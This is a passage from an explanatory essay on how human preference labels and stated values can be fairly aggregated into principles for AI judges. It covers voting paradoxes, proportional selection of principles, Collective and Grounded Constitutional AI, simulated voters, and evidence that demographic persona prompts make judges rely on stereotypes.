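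A conclusion-based rule is closer to collecting preference labels. It follows the annotators' verdicts but gives the developer no agreed reasons to write into the guidance.

A distance-based rule picks the consistent judgment set that contradicts the fewest of the annotators' individual judgments. A's set, which accepts both criteria and the answer, contradicts two of B's judgments and two of C's, for a total of four. B's and C's sets also total four, while rejecting everything totals five. The rule therefore needs a tie-breaker to choose between A's, B's and C's judgments.

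Even rules with similar aims can disagree on a larger agenda. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which 17 people judge five linked statements. The distance-based rule accepts all five. Another rule, which takes the judgments in order of support and skips any that would contradict those already accepted, rejects three.

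The threshold for a quota rule depends on how many statements can conflict at once. If $k$ is the size of the largest set of statements that is inconsistent only when taken as a whole, a statement needs the support of more than

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of the people. In the example, "accurate", "respectful" and "not acceptable" form such a set, so $k$ is 3 and the threshold is two thirds. Any three groups that each contain more than two thirds of the people have at least one person in common. That person would have to accept all three statements, which no consistent person does.

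With ten required criteria, $k$ is 11 and the threshold rises to about 91%. A 30% minority of annotators could then block any criterion it disliked, but so could a 10% minority. Blocking a criterion doesn't replace it, and a judge that still has to pick a winner will probably fall back on its default preference.

List and Pettit discuss two more escapes. One gives up universal domain and relies on people's judgments being similar enough. If annotators differ only in how strict they are, they can be ordered from most lenient to strictest, and if their number is odd, majority voting will reproduce the middle annotator's judgments. These are consistent, but they may be far from what people at either end want. Discussion might bring a group closer together, but annotators who label pairs separately don't have that discussion, and Slavkovik warns that people who talk until they agree don't always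 do so fairly or democratically.

The other gives up anonymity by letting one person decide, perhaps only when a paradox arises and with a right of appeal. A developer who edits the final list already has this power, and usually no one can appeal the developer's decisions.

### A majority for every principle and against the list

Criteria can cause trouble even when nothing links them logically. Suppose five people vote separately on whether to include three principles in the guidance, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, use the same pattern of votes:

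| | Set out several positions | Admit uncertainty | Be polite | Results the person disagrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Each principle passes by three votes to two, so all three go into the guidance. But three of the five people each disagree with two of the three results. If everyone then voted on the whole list, supporting it only if they agreed with most of it, the list would lose three to two. A list without any of these principles would win by the same margin. This is Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

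The paradox can't occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the votes across the questions. For it to occur, more than half of the people would each have to disagree with more than half of the results, so more than a quarter of all the individual votes would be on the losing side. In the table, the winning side averages only 60%.

Passing this test does not show how the minority fares. In the earlier example with 70 preference pairs, the average majority is 94%, yet the minority loses on all 14 contested pairs.

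Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that there is always a compromise list that differs from the majority result on fewer than half of the questions and does not lose an overall vote. If the group drops politeness from the list, the list passes by four votes to one, since everyone but Person 3 agrees with two of the three decisions, while Person 3 now disagrees with all three. A list can therefore gain majority support by making one person's position worse.

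### Voting on criteria or on whole answers

Ostrogorski's paradox brings the problem closer to a judge's daily work. It was originally about elections, in which most voters can support a party that opposes the majority view on most issues. Grandi gives an example with three voters, two parties and three issues. The same pattern can occur when three annotators compare two answers on three criteria and each prefers the answer that wins on more of them:

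| | Accuracy | Tone | Detail | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | First | Second | Second | Second |
| Annotator 2 | Second | Second | First | Second |
| Annotator 3 | First | Second | First | First |
| Majority | First | Second | First | Second |

The winner depends on what the annotators vote on. If they vote on each criterion separately, the first answer wins on accuracy and detail, so a rubric with equal weights selects it. If they vote on whole answers, the second wins by two votes to one.

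This also affects reconstruction accuracy. The majority label for the pair would favour the second answer, but a judge that assessed every criterion as most annotators did and then counted the criteria would pick the first and be marked wrong. Rewriting the criteria more clearly wouldn't fix this, because the difference comes from the order of the steps. The developer could make the rubric match the label by giving tone more weight, even though no annotator did so.

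*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) defines Ostrogorski's paradox as any case where the result of voting on each question separately would lose a direct vote against some other set of decisions. Anscombe's paradox is the narrower case where that result would lose to its exact opposite. If everyone uses the same weights, a majority of at least three quarters on every question rules out both paradoxes. Without such a safeguard, checking whether any alternative would beat the question-by-question result can be computationally very hard. These results don't show how often either paradox occurs in preference data.

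### Where rubrics differ from ballots

The voting examples give every criterion equal weight, but people often care more about some than others. In the Anscombe table, Persons 1, 2 and 3 might each care more about the one principle they support than about the other two combined. All five people would then support the full list, and the paradox would disappear without any change in the votes. A developer who has only yes-or-no votes can't tell which situation applies.

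A rubric normally has one set of weights for everyone. Baharav and colleagues show that, in that case, the group can always find a set of decisions that doesn't lose an overall vote and matches the criterion-by-criterion result on criteria carrying more than half of the total weight. This guarantee fails if the voters have even two different sets of weights, and every set of decisions that doesn't lose an overall vote may then be very far from the criterion-by-criterion result. Using one set of weights makes it easier to combine people's judgments formally, but it doesn't settle their disagreement about priorities.

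Principles also have exceptions, such as "set out several positions unless the user asks for a recommendation". A developer can treat each exception as another question to vote on. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* also allows questions about the links. For example, annotators could vote on whether an answer needs both accuracy and respect or only one of them. But a complete agenda could soon become longer than the guidance. Developers usually let the judge decide how exceptions and priorities work, and Clifford and colleagues regard disagreement between executors as a sign of how much the text leaves open.

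A more basic difference is that annotators never voted for the inferred principles, and they may have had other reasons for their choices. When the judge applies a principle to a new pair, one language model is interpreting a sentence that another wrote. A majority among such principles doesn't show that most people agree with the result, and a principle that loses doesn't necessarily represent an overruled person. The theory would apply more directly if annotators voted on the distilled list before the developer used it.

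The standard theory also assumes that everyone judges every statement, but many principles don't apply to a given pair. A rule for guidance has to specify whether a principle that doesn't apply counts as an abstention, and what to do when only one or two principles apply.

### Whether egalitarian rules protect minorities

Majority and distance-based rules add up people's judgments, so a larger group can outweigh a smaller one. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies two alternatives. It measures a person's dissatisfaction by how many results they disagree with. A maximin rule minimises the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied person. An equity rule minimises the largest gap in dissatisfaction between any two people.

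Suppose seven people want all three principles in the Anscombe table and three people want none. Majority voting includes all three, so the smaller group loses on all three. Under a maximin rule, the list contains one or two of the principles, and nobody loses on more than two. This protects the minority, but six lists satisfy the rule equally well, so someone still has to choose one.

The protection doesn't depend on the size of the minority. If 99 people wanted all three principles and one wanted none, the maximin rule would allow the same six lists. That may be right if the one person has a serious objection, but an annotator who misread the instructions would have just as much influence. With anonymous labels, a developer can't easily tell the two apart. Rules based on justified representation give larger groups a stronger claim.

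An egalitarian rule also can only work when there are several decisions to trade off against each other. With only one contested pair, either verdict leaves somebody completely dissatisfied, so the maximin and equity rules both produce a tie. They don't help much with the Anscombe votes either. The maximin rule still permits the list with all three principles, because the worst-off people disagree with two results and no other list does better. Under the equity rule, all eight possible lists tie.

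Equity can even make everyone worse off. Botan and colleagues construct a case in which one outcome leaves one person disagreeing with one result and another person with three, while a second outcome leaves both disagreeing with four. The equity rule chooses the second because it is equal. They suggest this could suit a kindergarten teacher choosing toys, who may care more about preventing envy than about giving any child a favourite. It is harder to justify for a judge whose verdicts train a model, since the model would learn to write answers that nobody likes much.

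Botan and colleagues also prove that every rule satisfying either the maximin or the equity property sometimes rewards dishonest voting. A similar conflict arises when people score answers. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person rates an answer 3 out of 10 and two others rate it 6. The average is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting a 0. The median is 6 either way. Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the result doesn't reflect how strongly the dissenter dislikes the answer.

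### Treating principles as voters

So far, people have voted on principles. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the principles themselves could be treated as voters on a model's answers. They compare this to choosing between scientific theories, where one theory might be simpler and another more accurate. People could choose the principles in an earlier vote.

In the system Conitzer and colleagues propose, people would rank several answers and justify each ranking by stating how well the answers satisfy principles from a fixed menu. The system would learn to rate answers separately under each principle and to combine those ratings into an overall one, and it would judge new answers the same way. They report no test of it. Its main advantage over distilling guidance from bare labels is that people would state their reasons, so the system would have less to infer.

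The discursive dilemma can't arise when principles vote on a single pair of answers, because there is only one question to settle. With three answers, it can reappear as a cycle. Suppose the principle about several positions ranks them A, B, C, the one about uncertainty ranks them B, C, A, and the one about politeness ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the pairwise verdicts don't identify a best answer. Voting methods resolve such cycles differently. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three standard methods each put a different answer first.

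The number of principles on each side also starts to matter more than the number of people. If a list contains "set out several positions", "be balanced" and "give a recommendation", the first two will often favor the same response and outweigh the third. Removing one of these near-duplicates would leave a tie, even though nobody's preferences had changed. A minority could therefore gain or lose influence depending on how the software groups similar sentences.

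Learned weights could correct for duplicates, but they could also restore the majority's advantage. If 70% of people consistently rank answers by how well each sets out several positions, and 30% by how clearly each gives a recommendation, the single set of weights that best fits the pooled rankings will favour the 70% whenever the two principles conflict. The developer could still see from the stated reasons which principle was outweighed and which people had relied on it.

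## Giving each group a share of the principles

A single set of learned weights favours the 70% because it has to fit everyone's rankings at once. A developer could instead choose the list of principles the way voters elect a committee, with seats shared in proportion to support. The principles are the candidates, and the length of the list is the number of seats. Election theorists have worked out what "in proportion" should mean, and several teams have applied their definitions to text written by language models.

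### What a group of 30 can claim

Suppose 100 people together choose ten principles, and each marks every candidate principle they approve of. Seventy approve the same ten, all versions of "set out several positions". The other 30 approve a different ten, all about giving clear recommendations.

Approval voting fills the list with the principles with the most approvals. Each of the majority's principles has 70 approvals and each of the minority's has 30, so the majority takes all ten places. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) point out in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that a group of 51% can fill every seat on a committee this way. The ranking in Inverse Constitutional AI has much the same effect.

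Their minimum standard, justified representation, says that if $n$ voters fill $k$ seats, any $n/k$ of them who agree on a candidate should not go completely unrepresented. Let $A_i$ be the set of candidates that person $i$ approves. A winning set $W$ fails the standard if there is a group $S$ such that

$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad \bigcap_{i \in S} A_i \neq \emptyset, \qquad A_i \cap W = \emptyset \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

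Here $n/k$ is 10, so a list fails if it has nothing the 30 approve of. Adding a single principle about recommendations is enough for the list to pass, because all 30 then approve of something on it.

Aziz and colleagues therefore add a stronger standard, extended justified representation. If at least $\ell \cdot n/k$ members of a group all approve the same $\ell$ candidates, at least one of them must approve of $\ell$ winners. The group of 30 is three times the smallest size that can claim a seat, so it gets three seats, and the group of 70 gets seven. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) also defines an intermediate version, under which the group's members need only approve of $\ell$ winners between them, so three seats could each please a different member. Any committee that meets the extended standard also meets both weaker ones (*A Polynomial-time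 Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation*, 2017).

| Rule or standard | Places for the 70 | Places for the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 10 | 0 |
| Justified representation | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |
| Proportional justified representation | 7 | 3 |
| Extended justified representation | 7 | 3 |

The Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed a rule in 1895 that meets the extended standard. Each person contributes 1 point for the first principle on a list that they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the rule picks the list with the most points. The majority's seventh principle and the minority's third each add 10 points (70/7 and 30/3). An eighth for the majority would add only 8.75, and a fourth for the minority 7.5, so the list divides seven to three. Finding the best list can take a computer a very long time when approvals overlap. A faster version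 that fills one seat at a time, which Sweden used briefly in the early 1900s, can violate even basic justified representation when there are six or more seats.

The number of principles determines how large a minority must be to be guaranteed one. With five principles, the usual number in Inverse Constitutional AI, a group needs 20 of the 100 people. The group of 30 would therefore be guaranteed one principle, but a group of 15 would not.

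This example also makes the standards look better than they are, because the two groups approve none of the same principles. Suppose instead that all 100 people approve eight principles, such as accuracy and politeness. The 70 also approve two about setting out positions, and the 30 approve two about recommendations. A list with the eight shared principles and the majority's two meets the extended standard, since each of the 30 already approves of eight principles on the list and the standard entitles them to only three. Thiele's rule picks the same list. For the last place, the majority's second principle adds 70/10, or 7 points, while the minority's first would add 30/9, or 3.3.

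The standards guarantee people a share of principles they like, but those may not include any of the disputed ones. A developer could hold a separate vote on the disputed principles, but the list would need to include four of them to guarantee 30 people one they like.

### Writing the candidates as well as choosing them

A committee election starts with a fixed set of candidates, but anyone can write a new principle. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write statements that people might agree on, then choose among them proportionally.

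Their standard, balanced justified representation, assigns each person to one statement on the list, with the same number of people per statement, give or take one. The list fails if $n/k$ or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below it. In the example with no common ground, two principles about recommendations would cover only 20 of the 30. The remaining ten would be assigned a principle they didn't approve of, and ten people are enough to be entitled to a place on the list. The list therefore needs three principles about recommendations, as under extended justified representation.

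To build the list, the program requests the statement that would most please the least satisfied member of some group of ten people. It adds that statement, sets aside the ten people who like it most, and repeats the process with the remaining 90, and so on until it has ten statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the list always meets their standard if a language model can perfectly predict how highly any person would rate any statement and can always find the best statement for a group among all those anyone could write. The model must also take in enough people's views at once. In this example, no process could guarantee representation if the model could read only nine people's views at a time. For very large populations, random samples are enough if opinions have some structure, which the researchers measure with the VC dimension.

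Real models only approximate this. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the views of 100 US residents about abortion. Its predicted ratings were off by 0.93 points on average on a seven-point scale, and it correctly ordered 86.7% of pairs of unequal ratings. It did badly when a single prompt asked it both to find people who might agree and to write a statement for them. The researchers instead used a clustering program to find the people, had GPT-4o write several statements, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

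For a pilot in August 2024, they produced five statements on abortion this way and showed them to 100 new people, assigning 20 to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", only slightly more than the 78 who gave those ratings to a list GPT-4o had written from a single request. The more elaborate process came closer to proportionality. At most five people could jointly complain about its list by pointing to a statement on the other list, compared with nine for the simpler list. It would take 20 such people to violate proportionality.

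Each of these statements expresses a whole viewpoint, while a principle in a judge's guidance, such as "be polite", covers one aspect of an answer. Fish and colleagues avoided statements about single aspects because they expected those to produce a list of vague, inoffensive ones, much like the eight shared principles above. Their method would work better for a list of short paragraphs, each describing a complete policy for grading answers, than for a list of one-line rules.

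### Collective Constitutional AI: a veto instead of a share

The best-known attempt to get principles from the public used a different idea of fairness. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, asked 1,002 American adults for rules for an AI chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's statements. Moderators removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275 statements.

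Polis sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed 85% in each.

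The score protects a small group from rules it dislikes. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one support "set out several positions". Its score is 0.19, far too low to pass, even though most participants agree with it. "Give a recommendation" would also score 0.19 if the percentages were reversed, so both principles would be left out. A principle of politeness with 90% support in each group scores 0.81 and passes. Each group can block a principle, but neither is guaranteed one of its own. A judge with this guidance would have to settle the dispute about recommendations some other way.

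Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious prompts, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its principles.

### Grounded Constitutional AI: reasons and values

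*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) combines distillation from preference pairs with a form of proportional selection. Its method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from the objection that a label doesn't show why someone chose an answer. In one HelpSteer2 pair, a user writes a sentence of nonsense words, and the annotator prefers the longer of two requests for clarification. The annotator wrote that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive, but a program given only the label might infer a preference for detail.

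The method therefore draws half its principles from annotators' written reasons in HelpSteer2 and half from the PRISM survey, in which people, before talking to an AI system, described the values one should follow. PRISM fills a gap in HelpSteer2, because people comparing ordinary answers seldom have reason to mention rare dangers. Words about fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements and 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons.

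A language model turns each text into general principles, and the program groups similar ones. For the stated values, it uses proportionally fair clustering, which applies the idea behind justified representation to distances between embeddings. A large enough set of similar statements therefore gets a cluster close to it. The researchers let a cluster represent as few as three statements. A language model then summarises the five principles nearest the centre of each cluster.

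Bell and colleagues advise against fair clustering for principles drawn from preference pairs. Someone who writes down their values chooses the subject, but an annotator can only react to the prompts they get, which may never touch on their most serious concerns. The shares would therefore reflect the mix of prompts rather than the annotators' priorities. If a third of the prompts were about code, principles about code could get a third of the places, even if no annotator cared much about code.

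The final selection, which takes the top five principles from each source, undoes some of the proportionality. The program scores each principle from preference pairs by dividing its number of correct verdicts by the number of relevant pairs plus nine. In the earlier example with 14 contested pairs, the majority's principle would score 9.8/23, or 0.43, and the minority's 4.2/23, or 0.18. For stated values, the program ranks clusters by how close together their members are, as a rough sign of consensus. Three people who used nearly the same words could therefore outrank 30 who expressed one value in many ways.

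Bell and colleagues showed 51 people the resulting list beside one from Inverse Constitutional AI, also with ten principles.

| Question | Preferred the Grounded list | Preferred the Inverse list | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| For personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI in the United States | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a pluralistic community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

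Another 50 people saw six principles one at a time, three from each list. Their ratings of the two lists did not differ significantly for personal use, for governing AI or on six of seven other qualities. The exception was fairness, on which the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI averaged 4.33 out of 5 and the others 4.08.

Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts, and the two lists suggest how. Nearly every principle on the Inverse list concerns clarity, detail or helpfulness, and four cover detail or clear structure in similar words. Each principle is unobjectionable alone, but together they omit truthfulness and bias, which the Grounded list includes. Factual accuracy was the reason people gave most often for their preferences.

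The survey is good evidence for asking people about their values. It provides little evidence about proportional selection, because the Grounded list also drew on written reasons and a second dataset, and nobody tested a version that used ordinary clustering. The researchers also didn't check whether people with minority views felt better represented. In half of the 20 responses that favoured the Inverse list, people expected it to produce more direct answers, which is close to what the 30 want in the street example.

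Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model trained on the Grounded list made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, while the model trained on the other list did so in 37%. The researchers still call their lists only candidates, because the people concerned have never seen or approved the principles.

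### Simulated people in place of voters

Simulation-augmented generation (SAGE) selects viewpoints separately for each question. Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) propose it in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* for questions about what people ought to do, where they worry that a model will steer users towards its own conclusions. The model picks a relevant population, simulates its members' judgments, and combines them into an answer, showing whose judgments it used.

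Consulting a thousand simulated people for every question would be slow. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to pick about ten who represent the rest. In the simplest version, each of the $n$ people starts with a budget of 1, and each of the $k$ places costs $n/k$. The program gradually lowers the rating at which a person counts as approving a response, and selects a response as soon as its supporters can pay for it together. With 100 people and ten places, each place costs 10, so a group of 30 who approve the same responses can pay for three.

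The researchers prove that a modest random sample can represent a huge population. By their formula, about 9,000 people are enough for the whole world if a group's claim may be off by four percentage points. The guarantee weakens as the simulated people differ more from the real ones, and the experiments didn't measure that difference. They tested only whether the chosen responses represented the other simulated people. On political questions and personal advice, the method did so more often than ordinary clustering or random choice, but its success rate fell as the number of places rose.

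One of their examples shows that proportionality can leave a small group unrepresented. Asked whether pension fund managers may consider ethics when they invest, about 80% of the simulated people agreed. With four places to fill, a group needed 25% to be entitled to one, so the dissenters were not entitled to any. Random choice and ordinary clustering both included dissenting responses and failed the test because they gave the majority fewer places than it was entitled to.

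Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that such syntheses should help a group understand itself, not produce binding decisions. A judge's guidance is closer to a binding decision, because the judge's verdicts shape a model that many people will use. This is a reason for developers to let real people vote on a list of principles before adopting it, however well the simulations perform.

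### From places on the list to verdicts

Critics can object that a proportional list may contradict itself. Under seven principles the judge should set out several positions, under three it should recommend one, and none of the standards above requires the chosen principles to be compatible. For An and Du, a constitution raises open questions about whose principles it contains, which of them conflict and how to break ties. Defenders can reply that lists chosen by majority support also contain conflicts, and that an open conflict at least shows the developer where a decision is needed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests having people who chose different principles judge sample cases in which those principles conflict. If many of them reach the same outcome, the developer can adopt it without settling which principle matters more.

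Proportional selection requires knowing which principles each person approves of, but a preference label shows only which answer someone chose. The developer can ask people directly, as Collective Constitutional AI did, though its participants cast only about 38 votes each on a much larger pool of statements. A language model could predict the missing votes. For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend checking the result by letting participants vote on the finished list alongside statements that other participants wrote. The developer would adopt the list only if none of those statements revealed a group with a justified complaint. These steps cost more than distilling principles from 70 anonymous labels, but far less than collecting a new preference dataset.

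The most serious objection is that a place on the list may not change any verdicts. If the judge follows the majority of its principles, "set out several positions" wins every contested pair by seven to three, and it would also win if the minority had no places. Training a reward model on the principles' verdicts brings other problems. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat principles as voters, ask whether such training respects basic conditions on voting, and construct a counterexample with only two weighted principles.

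A developer can give each group influence in proportion to its share of the principles by drawing one principle at random for each comparison, as the original Constitutional AI did. The minority's three principles would then decide about three in ten contested pairs. This slightly lowers reconstruction accuracy, and the judge may give opposite verdicts on two identical pairs. The trained model might still not reflect the minority's preferences, because a model that simply maximises its average score would set out several positions every time.

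## Writing separate guidance for different groups and users

When one list contains both "set out several positions" and "give a clear recommendation", the judge must choose between them on every contested pair. A developer can avoid this by writing one text for the 70% who want several positions and another for the 30% who want a recommendation. A principle then no longer needs support from people who disagree with it. In the example with 70 pairs, "give a clear recommendation" scored −5.6 against the pooled labels and dropped out. The 30% label an average of 4.2 contested pairs, so the same principle scores +4.2 against their labels alone and stays in.

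Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for separate texts in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. They cite work in the social sciences and humanities that describes a society as groups with different value systems, which a single average would misrepresent. Separate texts also give each person consistent verdicts, which a random draw from a proportional list may not. But the texts have to capture real differences between people, and someone has to decide which text applies when.

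### Two groups in the PRISM data

Findeis and colleagues tested separate constitutions on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people from many countries compared answers from 21 language models. The PRISM paper reports that people born in one region ranked Mistral-7b higher than average, while people born in another ranked Llama-2-7b lower than average. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs of answers in which the first group preferred Mistral-7b's and 80 in which the second group rejected Llama-2-7b's. They learned a constitution from each set and had GPT-4o apply both constitutions to both sets.

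| Labels to recover | No constitution | First group's constitution | Second group's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (30 pairs) | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Second group (80 pairs) | 57.1% | 37.9% | 61.5% |

Each constitution fitted its own group's labels best, but on the other group's labels it did worse than using no constitution. The first group's constitutions favoured concise answers, while the second group's often asked for more detail, so a shared constitution could hardly have suited both groups.

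The test exaggerates the contrast, though. The researchers chose groups already known to differ, then used only the pairs that showed the difference, so the first constitution may partly describe how Mistral-7b writes. The judge also labelled the same pairs used to generate the constitutions. Even so, the second group's constitution improved agreement by only 4.4 points, about the same as the standard deviation across six runs. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could pick whichever explanation of a group's labels supports a prejudice.

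### How many texts to write

With one text per person, everyone's preferences are represented, but nobody can inspect them all. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure this trade-off with two quantities. Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their assigned value system reproduces, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar value systems disagree, so it is low when two of them are nearly redundant. The researchers look for the number of value systems that maximises

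$$\frac{\text{conciseness}}{1 - \text{representativeness}}$$

In the 70-pair example, a single text that follows the majority has 94% representativeness. Two texts would raise this to 100% and disagree on 20% of the pairs.

The researchers tested the idea on 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. Their algorithm describes each value system as a set of weights on time, cost and comfort. It assigns each traveller to the set that best predicts their choices, adjusts each set to fit the travellers assigned to it, and repeats the two steps.

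One value system represented 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, two represented 81.5% and three 84.5%. The ratio was highest with two, but the researchers preferred three because the second system had added so little. About 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. Business travellers made up 9% of the sample but 23% of the group that valued time. The algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, so this is some evidence that it found real groups.

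A developer can't use the ratio to decide whether to split the guidance at all, because conciseness is undefined for a single text. The algorithm didn't determine the number of groups either, since it used as many as the researchers allowed, up to 12. It also needed several choices from each person, which a dataset of anonymous labels doesn't provide.

### Guidance for one person

Findeis and colleagues also wrote constitutions of three principles each for two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences. For the user with 12 labels, the personal constitution raised agreement from 83% to 93%, a little more than one label. For the user with nine, agreement rose from 89% to 94%, about half a label. Neither constitution beat the unguided judge on the other user's labels. The experiment tested no new pairs, so it shows that personal constitutions can differ but not that they predict what a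 person will prefer next.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses personal reward models, which need fewer labels from each person but can't be read like a list of principles. The method first learns a few scoring functions from many people's labels. It then represents person $n$ by a weight for each function:

$$R_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k}\, v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the score from function $k$ and $w_{n,k}$ is the person's weight, which can be negative. Adding a new person requires estimating only $K$ weights, and Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to do this. A developer could try the same with written guidance, keeping one list of principles and learning how much each person cares about each principle.

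Shared criteria may still miss what some people care about. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of ten judges, each with its own rubric, to predict the ratings of 14 personas played by a language model, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. The combined score explained 58% of the variation in ratings when each came from a randomly chosen persona, and about 70% of the variation in the personas' average rating. With a separate formula for each persona, the figure ranged from 44% for the child to 69% for the student. Sprejer and colleagues think the personas differed mainly in how consistently they rated, but the ten criteria may also have suited some better than others.

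### One model playing several roles

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write five rubrics for each prompt, one each as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. Each rubric has about three to seven yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. They then remove exact duplicates and combine the remaining criteria into one rubric.

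Using these roles can catch problems that a single evaluator misses. When a prompt asked for the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, the ordinary rubric rewarded answers for listing them all, while the combined rubric rewarded them for admitting that this was impractical and setting a narrower scope.

On RewardBench 2, the small model Qwen2.5-3B scored 51.2% with the combined rubric and 40.3% with a rubric from one general evaluator. Asking the general evaluator five times raised the score only to 43.9%, so most of the gain came from the roles rather than from extra criteria. Training with the combined rubrics also raised a model's score on HealthBench-Hard to 32.1%, compared with 28.7% for the best alternative.

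These results are good evidence that the method finds neglected aspects of quality, but they provide little evidence about how it handles groups with conflicting preferences. No real user or educator contributed a criterion, and most of the test questions have answers that are objectively better or worse. The method also combines all the criteria in one rubric, so if the user role asks for a clear recommendation and the educator role asks for several positions, the winning answer depends on how the two criteria are weighted.

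### Telling a judge which group to represent

A developer with no labels from a group might tell the judge to answer as a member of that group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this on 23 open models using 43,402 ratings from 971 people, who had rated how polite emails were, how intimate tweets were and how offensive Reddit comments were on a five-point scale. For each text, the researchers compared the model's predicted distribution of ratings with that of the group it was supposed to represent.

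Averages would have hidden some differences. Four men and four women rated a comment about men making laws on women's bodies, and both groups had the same average. But the men all chose the second or third point on the scale, while two women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. The researchers therefore used a score based on how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones:

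$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \left|P_k - Q_k\right|$$

Here $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of predicted and real ratings at or below point $k$, and a perfect match scores 1.

Without any profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile to base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, improved the match for every group shown in the main comparison. In instruction-tuned models, the kind developers normally use as judges, it improved the match for White people, men, and people with a college degree or no more than a high-school education, but worsened it for Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees.

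The profiles did the most harm on offensiveness ratings. Telling an instruction-tuned judge to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.074, the same as moving about 30% of its predicted ratings one step in the wrong direction. The drop was 0.087 for Black women. The profiles did not lower the match for any minority group on politeness ratings.

The judges seem to have relied on stereotypes. The next table compares how far each group's average offensiveness rating differed from the overall average, on a scale from 0 to 1, with how far the profile shifted the instruction-tuned judges' ratings.

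| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive, but the judges overestimated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's, but the judges predicted that women would be more offended. Rewording the prompt as an interview, in which the annotator states their background, made the effect negative for all 16 groups.

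Some of the apparent differences between groups came from differences in the number of annotators. Several people's ratings usually cover more of the scale than one person's, and a model can match a wide spread more easily. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, most of the base models' gaps between groups shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank, but all of these models still matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones.

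The researchers compared the judge's scores with and without a profile against the same human ratings, so the number of annotators doesn't explain the harm from prompting. After they resampled the annotators and the judges, the overall loss for Black annotators was still 0.033, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 0.048.

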